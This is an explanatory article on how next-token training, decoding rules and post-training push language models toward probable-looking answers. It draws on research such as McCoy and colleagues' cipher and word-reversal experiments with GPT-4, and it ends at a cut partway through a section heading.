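# How next-token training biases language models toward probable, complete-looking outputs

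## What does next-token training reward?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next small piece of text in a very large body of existing writing. People then use them for tasks other than text prediction, such as decoding a cipher, counting the letters in a list, or saying that the answer to a question is unknown. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training still affects such tasks, and that models are more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even where likelihood has no bearing on what is right. A related suspicion is that, because training text consists largely of finished documents, a model may produce something that looks finished when it should have left a gap.

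Both ideas depend on what next-token training rewards. It doesn't reward picking the most likely word every time, though people often assume it does.

### Tokens and the chain of predictions

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. Many developers build their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols and replaces it with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the method with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, which becomes d, and the string shrinks to dcddc. Then dc becomes e, which leaves ede. The same procedure, run on web text, turns an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Common words usually become single tokens, while a rare word may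 take several, so the frequency of words in text affects how a model represents them even before training begins.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". This factorisation, the chain rule of probability, is exact. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that a good enough next-token predictor can therefore represent, in principle, any distribution over sequences, including one over correct solutions to problems. This doesn't determine which distribution a model learns in training.

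In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict real text. At each position it receives the true preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that really came next. Researchers call this method teacher forcing. A bad guess at the tenth token doesn't affect the prediction of the eleventh, because the model receives the true tenth token regardless. In use, the model has no true text to rely on and continues from its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish strictly between the two situations and attribute certain planning failures to teacher forcing in training.

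### Log loss on a 70/30 split

Pretraining minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, summed over all positions. With natural logarithms, the loss for a single token is 0 nats if the model gave the true token probability 1, 0.69 nats at probability 0.5, and 4.61 nats at probability 0.01.

Suppose token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time. The average loss then depends on the model's prediction as follows.

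| Probability the model gives to A | Cost when A follows | Cost when B follows | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.70. Moving from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the model's loss by 0.35 nats whenever A comes but raises it by 3.40 whenever B comes, so its average loss is higher than if it had given each token a probability of 0.5. In general, the average log loss is the entropy of the true frequencies plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the predicted ones. No model can reduce the entropy (0.61 here), and the divergence is zero only when the predictions match the true frequencies (it is 0.78 for the prediction of 0.99). Statisticians call a penalty with this property strictly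 proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives ordinary cross-entropy as the canonical example.

Real models come close to this ideal, at least on average. A model is calibrated at the token level if the tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to correct the probabilities of 45 public models after training and reduced log loss by less than 0.34%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. If a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, simply lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have removed such an easily corrected error. They also found that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated about the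 meaning of their answers when those answers are a word or a sentence long. An average over ordinary text may still hide considerable error on rare kinds of text, such as enciphered messages.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a predictor that ignores context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated but useless. It always ranks the most common tokens highest. Actual models fall between that predictor and a fully informed one. McCoy and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to predict that models with such partial information will lean toward answers that are common in general.

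Training drives the model to match the frequencies in its training text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data distribution, which the model moves toward as it minimises the loss, from the set of valid answers to a query, which is external to the model. Pretraining on general text has no explicit tie to those valid answers. If 30% of the relevant documents continue with a mistake, the best prediction under log loss gives the mistake a probability of 30%.

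### Stopping is a prediction too

Before training, developers join their documents into one long stream, with a special end-of-text token after each document. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which they then cut the stream into fixed-length training windows, regardless of where documents begin and end. The end-of-text token is in the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at every position. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) shows that this is the probability that the text ends there, given everything before it. In use, the model generates text until it produces this token or reaches a length limit. A base model thus has no separate test for whether a task is done, and stops where texts with the same beginning tended to stop.

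Texts tend to stop when their writers have finished, as a letter does after the signature or a recipe after the last step. Most exceptions come from how the data is prepared. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the developers of Gopher, a DeepMind model, cropped each document to at most about 30,000 bytes and put the end token after the crop, so in long documents it could follow an arbitrary cut. Most documents were far shorter than that. Cutting the stream into windows causes a different problem. According to *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), most documents have fewer than 2,048 tokens, but simply joining them splits some across windows of that size. Smarter packing keeps these documents whole and adds only 0.0024% more training sequences on web text. A split across windows deprives the model of some context for real endings, but it doesn't teach false ones,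 because there is no end token at the cut.

Training a network to predict the end token also changes what it tracks. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared otherwise identical networks trained with and without the end token on three tasks. The experimenters forced every network to continue to the correct length, so that the decision to stop could not affect the result. The networks with the end token still did worse on sequences longer than those in training, and their internal states tracked the length of the output so far. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) recounts that, on a language of nested brackets, networks without the token handled sequences up to ten times longer than any in training. It also cites translation models that stop too early and image-captioning models, tuned on long captions, that continue after describing everything relevant. So training pulls models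 toward the usual length and shape of the training texts, which need not be short.

### From probabilities to an answer

At each step, the model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

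In the earlier 70/30 case, a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes A 70% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding writes A every time, even though the model still gives B a 30% probability. If A is the right answer in 70% of cases and B in the rest, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time, while sampling at temperature 1 is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero, so their error counts reflect which answer ranked first but not how close the second was.

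Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, while one token follows B with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.06, although starting with B would have led to one with probability 0.36. Searching every sequence for the most probable one is impractical because, as Baptista and colleagues note, the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. They also report that a three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, using greedy decoding, multiplied 473 by 45 and wrote 21385 instead of 21285. Greedy decoding repeats such an error on every attempt because it always picks the most probable token, whereas random sampling raised the chance of the correct answer.

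### What the later stages optimise

Developers typically train a current model in three stages (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). The first is pretraining, and the other two are called post-training. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. It uses log loss, as pretraining does, but only over the tokens of the response (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The model still does best by matching frequencies, but in a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text.

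In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates a response, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes scores from a second network that has learned people's preferences between responses from scores given by a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an openly documented model, describes the second kind. The model's developers check mathematical answers against the known result and reward generated code only if it passes every test.

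Such a score changes the best strategy in the 70/30 example. If the model earns one point for a correct token and writes A with probability p, it earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p on average, which is highest when p is 1. Under log loss, the best p is 0.7. In practice, many developers restrain this effect by adding a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same argument in general form and tests it on Qwen3-4B, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.163 on average across seven benchmarks. Further supervised tuning cut the gap to 0.034, whereas further reinforcement learning on the same examples made its confidence less reliable. All the tuning used examples of the benchmark tasks, so the small gap may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. However, Nakkiran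 and colleagues found a similar effect in instruction-tuned models, which lost the calibration of their base versions.

Pretraining does much to determine which answer a model treats as most probable. Decoding and reinforcement learning seem to be the main reasons the model then gives that answer disproportionately often.

### Five places where a bias could enter

McCoy and colleagues divide the pressures on a model into its training task, its training text and its architecture. They set instruction tuning aside because pretraining is much longer. Adding decoding and post-training gives five possible causes of an error, and a single error can be consistent with all five. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to count 29 letters and answered 30.

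1. The objective: under log loss, how common a number is in text is useful information whenever the count is uncertain.
2. The data: 30 occurs in writing much more often than 29, and a model with some other objective would meet the same imbalance.
3. The network: a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, may simply count badly.
4. Decoding: a slight preference for 30 becomes 30 every time.
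5. Post-training: if the scoring favoured one definite number, the model would have little reason to express doubt.

To tell these apart, experimenters need tasks in which probability should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues use deterministic tasks, in which each input has exactly one correct output, and vary three quantities. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question. It is high for "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and very low for "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", although either could be the correct decoding of a secret message. Input probability is how likely the input text is. When the task is to put a sentence into cipher, "In a word, everything has been complicated there" is a more probable input than "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily". Task frequency is how often the training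 text illustrates the task. For example, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places is about 60 times as common in Internet text as one that shifts every letter by two. The first is no simpler, but web forums use it to hide spoilers.

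## Why would a text predictor favour probable answers?

McCoy and colleagues derive the influence of output probability from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a prior expectation in the light of evidence. They treat the model's task as finding the output with the highest probability given the input, written P(output | input). Bayes' rule gives

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

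The input is the same for every candidate answer, so dividing by P(input) doesn't change their order. The output with the highest P(output | input) is therefore the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor is the likelihood. For a cipher, this is the probability that enciphering the candidate would produce exactly the enciphered message. The second factor, the prior, is the probability of the candidate as a piece of text before anyone has looked at that message.

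On a deterministic task, the prior should be irrelevant if the model computes the likelihood exactly. A message in the 13-letter shift cipher has only one correct decoding, so every other sentence has a likelihood of zero, and zero times any prior is still zero. That leaves the correct decoding as the only possible answer, however odd it is. But a neural network rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates can have some likelihood, and the prior then helps to decide among them.

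### An owl where "own" should be

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a message in the 13-letter cipher decodes, up to its last word, as "they are building a bridge of their", and the last word is "bjy". Shifting each letter back by 13 places gives "owl". Nearly every reader would expect "own", whose enciphered form is "bja". A model that has learned the cipher fairly well, but not perfectly, might have these estimates:

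| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of "bjy" | Product | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 86% |
| owl | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.000098 | 14% |

The model's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" by 980 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 6,000 to 1, so "own" is about six times as probable overall. Greedy decoding would write "own" every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would produce "owl" about once in seven attempts.

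If the decoding error were a tenth as large, the likelihood of "bjy" given "own" would be 0.0001. The product for "own" would drop to 0.00006, making "owl" about 1.6 times as probable. If the right word had a prior of 0.001, it would have been more probable than "own" even at the original error rate, with a product of 0.00098 against 0.0006.

If the message had ended in "bja", even the weaker model would have answered "own" with near certainty, because the prior and the likelihood would both have favoured that word. An experimenter who tested only ordinary sentences might well conclude that the model could decode the cipher.

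Relying on the prior is also sensible on average. If such sentences end in "own" 6,000 times for every "owl", and the model misreads "own" as "owl" once in a thousand times, then about six of every seven apparent "owl"s are really "own"s. A predictor that allows for this has a lower log loss than one that treats every apparent "owl" as real. Relying on the prior fails when someone deliberately chooses unusual answers, as an experimenter does, or when a user's problem happens to have an unusual answer.

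### What the argument predicts

The less well a model has learned a task, the more the prior should influence its answers. A cipher that is rare in the training text gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so it estimates the likelihood less accurately and makes more errors on improbable answers. On a task the model has mastered, the probability of the answer should make no difference. But GPT-4's accuracy at decoding the 13-letter shift cipher fell from 51% on the most probable sentences to 13% on the least probable.

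McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to matter less than output probability, because they think input probability affects a model mainly through what it was trained on. The training data is more likely to contain the enciphered form of "time" than that of "emit", so a model may handle "time" better whether it is encoding or decoding the word. Output probability has this effect too, but it also influences the model's answer whenever the model is uncertain, which is often.

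When the model makes an error, its answer should also fit the input fairly well and use more common wording than the correct answer. When GPT-4 had to decode a message whose correct decoding was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", it wrote "Annabeth" for "Annathon", which fits this prediction. It also wrote "Prophetic" for "Copyright". "Prophetic Users" is hardly a more common phrase than "Copyright Users", so this second error looks more like a misreading than a preference for probable text.

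McCoy and colleagues argue that some answers are harder for language models to produce than others, but they explicitly do not argue that models cannot produce the harder ones. Bayes' rule sets no minimum size for the bias toward probable answers. The bias shrinks as the estimate of the likelihood improves, and a perfect model would not show it.

### A description of the problem, not of the network

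McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve, and they expect its behaviour to resemble that of a system that solves the problem by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. They do not claim that the model actually performs this calculation. The distinction goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the procedure that approximates the solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The Bayesian argument belongs entirely to the computational level.

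*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach, arguing that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from the ideal show what needs explaining at the other levels of analysis. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but when experimenters asked GPT-4 for probabilities of logically related events, its answers systematically broke such rules. GPT-4 wrote these probabilities out as answers, and they need not match the ones it assigns to tokens, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the formula describes the model's mechanism.

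The argument applies to far more than text predictors. Any system that reads its input imperfectly but knows what is usual will do better on average by leaning toward it. Ku and colleagues note that Bayesian models have also explained much of human perception and language processing, and that people, like language models, more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. So a preference for likely answers is not by itself evidence that next-token training caused it. A text predictor differs in the source of its prior, which is the frequency of words and sentences in text. For example, writers mention 30 more often than 29, but that gives a person counting letters no reason to favour 30.

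### The curse of ambiguity

The argument depends on the model's estimates being imperfect. They are imperfect partly because some distributions are harder to learn than others. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a next-token distribution becomes harder to learn as the number of plausible next tokens grows. The paper measures ambiguity by the effective support size, which is the exponential of the entropy and equals k when k tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible. In the 70/30 case, where the entropy is 0.61 nats, the effective support size is about 1.8.

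Their theory concerns the last layer of a network, which turns a vector of h numbers representing the context into probabilities for a vocabulary of d tokens. They find four separate costs of ambiguity:

- Storage. The number of contexts whose distributions the layer can hold is proportional to hd/k, so a context with ten possible continuations takes up about as much room as ten contexts with one each.
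- Representation. Even with the best possible context vectors, h must be at least 2k before the layer can represent every set of k equally likely tokens exactly.
- Speed. After a long training time t, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is about k(d − k)/(td). When k is much smaller than d this is close to k/t, so ten possible continuations leave roughly ten times the error of one.
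- Noise. At each position the model learns from a single token, never from the true frequencies. If only one token is possible, this makes no difference. If many are, each example pulls the estimate toward whichever token happened to occur.

To test this on a whole network, Zucchet and colleagues generated text whose true next-word probabilities they knew. They counted which words follow each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, generated new text from those counts, and trained a four-layer transformer on 100 million tokens of it. Among word pairs that were equally frequent, the network's error grew with the number of possible next words. The network also consistently gave some probability to words that never followed the pair. Longer training and more parameters helped at all levels of ambiguity. As the theory predicts, larger context vectors helped mainly in the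 ambiguous cases, as did training on the full true distribution instead of single sampled words.

The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used OLMo-2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as a stand-in and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version departed from it. They estimated how common each context was by counting similar contexts in a sample of 100,000 text sequences. The same trend appeared, though less cleanly. Some rare contexts were easy to predict because the next token could be copied from earlier in the text. The larger model also falls well short of the true distribution, as they acknowledge, so the comparison measures how much two imperfect models disagree and only indirectly measures the error of either.

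The curse is only a limited explanation for mistakes on ciphers. A cipher message, read correctly, allows one continuation at every step, and contexts with one continuation are the easiest to learn at any given frequency. Models are more likely to struggle with a rare cipher because it is rare. A half-learned cipher might behave like an ambiguous context, with many continuations still open, but the experiments did not test that. The curse applies more directly to ordinary prose, where many words could come next and the model always gives some probability to words that could not.

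A model's probabilities can also be badly wrong when the prompt spells out the right ones. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked the small instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. It usually understood such requests, correctly identifying the family and the parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six common families of distribution. The error was already in the output probabilities before any decoding rule was applied, and the best remedy that needed no training removed only 19% of the error across their tests. Arabi and colleagues did not trace the cause, so a habit of writing "heads" in text is only a possible explanation. They also cite earlier evidence that post-training worsens this kind of mismatch.

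### Do models write their most probable text?

The Bayesian argument concerns the output that maximises P(output | input). Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable output overall. The most probable text often turned out to be terrible, although researchers had assumed for some years that a more thorough search would find better text.

The clearest demonstration came from machine translation. Translation systems usually used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) replaced it with an exact search. Adding a token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore drop any partial translation that is already less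 probable than the best complete one found so far, without missing the most probable translation. This made it feasible, though slow, to find the most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences.

The most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token, for 51.8% of the sentences. Greedy search and beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation because they missed the most probable output whenever it was empty. Overall, they missed it in 73.6% and 57.7% of cases respectively. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1. A stronger model reduced the problem but still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences.

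An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Take a good 40-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.8 (again an invented figure). The whole translation has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.00013. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the very start, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable. A greedy decoder would never choose it, because at the first step 0.001 is far below 0.8. The disadvantage of long outputs grows with each token, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all English sentences of more than 40 tokens.

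Translators do not normally produce empty translations, so that 0.001 is an error in the model. It is small at the step where it occurs, but enough to decide the outcome over the whole sentence. Banning the empty output did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the top-scoring translations were still only about a third to a half as long as the source. They concluded that the models have a general bias toward short outputs. Dividing the score by the length restored normal lengths, but exact search then did slightly worse than ordinary beam search on the sentences they could test. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty output ranks first and the best translation ranks tenth.

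Open-ended writing brought out a different fault, repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates soon settled into repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more candidates, the most probable continuation found was to stop at once, much as in translation. For the vast majority of phrases the researchers tried, each repetition raised the probability of another. They also plotted token probabilities and found that text written by people kept dipping to improbable words, whereas the probabilities of the beam-search text stayed high.

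Sampling from the model's full distribution did not solve the problem either, because it produced incoherent text that was less probable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability but together have too much. This resembles the leak that Zucchet and colleagues later measured. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

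It is less clear whether maximisation itself causes the repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that repetitive output correlates strongly with repetition in the training data. When they selectively blocked the network's attention to repeated words during training, the loops became much rarer. On their account, the model learns to repeat from its training data, and maximisation would then bring out that pattern.

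### Typical text and most probable text

Even a perfect model would rarely write its most probable text. Suppose a writer makes 100 independent choices, each time taking A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The most probable sequence is 100 As in a row, but its probability is only 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion, so in practice nobody would ever see it. Any particular sequence with 70 As and 30 Bs is far less probable, but there are so many of them that together they make up nearly 9% of the writer's output, and most of the rest is close to that mixture.

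Information theorists describe this using information content, the same negative logarithm as in log loss. Each token of the all-A sequence carries 0.36 nats. In a sequence with 70 As and 30 Bs, the average is 0.61 nats, which is the entropy of the choice, or the expected information per token. Sequences whose average is near the entropy form the typical set, and almost everything the writer produces belongs to it.

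*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) hypothesises that every word in natural-sounding text, not just the average word, has an information content close to the entropy, which is the expected information content given the words before it. When the two quantities were compared for human-written text, using a language model's probabilities, the differences clustered around zero. Human writing is thus about as surprising as expected, rather than as predictable as possible. The proposed decoding method favours tokens near the expected information content, even when that means passing over the most probable one.

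Under plain sampling, a model that matches its training text should produce unlikely words about as often as that text does, so one can't infer from the training objective alone that its output will be bland.

### Sharpening whole answers

Recent work has returned to high-probability text, this time for mathematics and programming. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This power distribution gives more weight to answers that are already probable. An α of 1 would leave the model's own distribution unchanged, and as α grows, the distribution concentrates on the single most probable answer.

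Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete texts and so takes account of where each choice leads. In the earlier two-token example where greedy decoding failed, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with A from 60% to 69%. The power distribution with α = 2 instead squares the probability of each complete text. The ten texts beginning with A have a probability of 0.06 each, and their squares add up to 0.036. The main text beginning with B has a probability of 0.36, whose square is 0.13, so B becomes the first token about 78% of the time.

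Computing it exactly would require adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a procedure from statistics. The model writes a stretch of text, then the algorithm picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The algorithm accepts or rejects the new version using a formula that compares the sharpened probabilities of the two versions and corrects for how easily the model proposes each one. After several rounds, the model moves on to the next stretch. This took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

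On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the new method. Most of the gain therefore came from low temperature alone. A version trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems solved 78.5%. On programming problems, the new method solved 57.3% and the trained version 53.7%. For these tasks, a model's more probable answers are more often right, and sampling can take advantage of this without a reward or further training. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports similar benefits from a method that cuts the waiting time more than tenfold.

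Sharpening helps only up to a point. Among the values Karan and Du tried, α = 4 gave the best results in mathematics, and they observe that maximising probability outright need not be best for reasoning. The same method could do harm elsewhere, because it strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. In the cipher example, α = 4 turns odds of 6 to 1 in favour of "own" into about 1,400 to 1, and "owl" all but disappears. If better decoding had already put "owl" ahead by 1.6 to 1, the same sharpening would raise its lead to about 7 to 1. Competition mathematics is a familiar kind of text, so success there is little evidence that sharpening helps with problems whose right answers are improbable.

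Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the power distribution explains the improved scores. They found that existing methods do not reach it with a realistic amount of computation. In practice, the methods keep the most probable candidates and drop the others, almost regardless of α. One such method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 63.1% at low temperature to 70.6%. A much cruder procedure reached 70.0% by writing 16 answers in parallel and keeping only copies of the four most probable every 64 tokens.

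Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best score of any method they tried, 78.4%. With the base version, the outputs became too short to be useful, because a text's probability is a product of factors below 1, and a shorter text has fewer of them. The earlier methods had avoided this problem only because they failed to match the power distribution, just as beam search had avoided the empty translation only by failing to find it. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning prevents the problem by teaching a model how long an answer should be.

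### What "high-probability output" can mean

Of two candidate answers of about the same length, the high-probability output is the one that is more likely as text, regardless of the question. "Own" can fairly be compared with "owl", but not with a full paragraph, which would be less probable simply because it is longer. It would make little sense to use the term for the most probable text of all, since that text may be empty or repeat itself endlessly.

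McCoy and colleagues built sets of test sentences that differed in probability but not in length, so length cannot account for a difference in accuracy between the sets. They took 100 sentences from a news service and used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some words with less probable ones, each with the same number of letters and tokens as the original. For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences, leaving the first and last words in place.

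Probable text doesn't necessarily look complete. An empty translation has a high probability but leaves the work undone, and text that repeats in a loop never ends. If models tend to produce answers that look finished, this more likely comes from how their training documents are usually structured than from a preference for probable text.

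## How much does accuracy depend on the probability of the right answer?

When McCoy and colleagues made the correct answers less probable, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on one task and by 81 on another. The drops differ partly because of the tasks and partly because of how the researchers lowered the probability and scored the answers.

### Three matched sets of sentences

Most of the tests use the three sets of 100 sentences described earlier, which are news sentences, the same sentences with less probable words, and shuffled versions of those. The news sentences are more predictable than ordinary news, so scores on them are close to a best case. McCoy and colleagues downloaded the 50 latest articles from Global Voices in June 2023 and ranked the sentences by the probability GPT-2 gave to each one's least probable token. They kept the 100 highest-ranked sentences, leaving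 out any with grammatical errors, unusual names, or mentions of violence, death or sex.

To make the medium-probability set, they used RoBERTa to suggest replacements for one token at a time. They accepted only tokens outside the top 90% of the predicted probability but inside the top 95%, which are unlikely but usually still grammatical. They generated about 20 versions of each sentence and picked the least probable grammatical one by hand.

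Sentences in all three sets average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens. Their negative log probability under GPT-2 is about 3.0, 4.4 and 7.3 nats per token, from the most to the least probable set. Once enciphered, the three sets are almost equally improbable, with average log probabilities of −303, −305 and −307. If a model decodes one set better than another, the probability of the enciphered input is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

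### GPT-4's scores on five tasks

The prompt for each task below included the rule and, except for acronyms, one worked example. The percentages are GPT-4's accuracy on the most and least probable answers.

| Task | What the model had to do | Most probable | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 decoding | Shift each letter back by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Word reversal | Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
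| Pig Latin decoding | Turn "ogsfray" back into "frogs", and so on | 83% | 28% |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Acronyms | Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

These figures come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models, such as OpenAI's o1, score higher. Even at the time, McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 reversed words much better in its chat interface than in the version they tested. They also had the model answer directly for these figures. When they asked it to work through the cipher step by step, it decoded more sentences correctly but still did better on probable sentences than on improbable ones.

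Scoring whole sentences also makes small differences in the error rate per token look large. A rot-13 answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly, apart from any quotation marks around it. If errors fell independently on each of a sentence's 20 or so tokens, an accuracy of 51% would mean errors in about 3% of tokens, and an accuracy of 13% would mean errors in about 10%. By this estimate, GPT-4 made about three times as many errors on the improbable sentences. For word reversal, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.15% to 3.2%, or roughly twentyfold, although accuracy fell only slightly more than it did on rot-13.

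Models from other companies also showed the effect. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 to the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across the five models and five tasks, output probability had a statistically significant effect in every case but two. Gemini 1.0 decoded no rot-13 sentences, so its score could not fall any lower, and Claude 3 formed common and rare acronyms about equally well. An experiment like this can detect the effect only in a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most tasks.

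### Is it probability or grammar?

The least probable sentences are also ungrammatical. "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings" breaks the rules of English word order, and a model might handle such text badly for reasons that have little to do with probability. Bad grammar does make a sentence less probable to a text predictor, but a critic could fairly ask whether accuracy would still depend on probability if all the sentences were grammatical.

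The medium-probability sentences are grammatical, so bad grammar can't explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did worse on them than on the original news sentences in rot-13, reversal and Pig Latin. Both models did worse still on the shuffled sentences. In one medium-probability Pig Latin example, the correct output was "yet with rust, there may even be another reform", but GPT-4 wrote "trust" instead of "rust". The medium-probability sentences do tend to be odd in meaning, though, which could explain the lower accuracy.

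Acronym tasks don't involve grammar or sentence meaning. The answer is a single word, such as STOPPED or the much rarer GAMELIN, and every input word comes from the same list of common words. All the words have seven letters and two tokens. GPT-4 still did better on common answers, but by only 9 points, while GPT-3.5 fell from 39% on common answers to 18% on rare ones. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, since there were 1,000 examples at each level of probability. The much larger drops on sentences may be due in large part to broken grammar and strange meaning.

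On two of the tasks, a model can also reach a probable answer without following the instruction. Someone who sees the words "paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True," can rearrange them into a sensible sentence without reversing anything. Article swapping allows the same shortcut, because repairing the misplaced articles produces the right answer. The shortcut fails on shuffled sentences because the right answer isn't a sensible sentence. Given a string that began "It few with it to lying take", GPT-4 wrote "It flew with a few kinds to take the lying", which read more like English but added a word, "flew", that was not in the input. This behavior fits the Bayesian argument well, but the shortcut means that 83% overstates how well GPT-4 could swap articles.

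### When input and output change together

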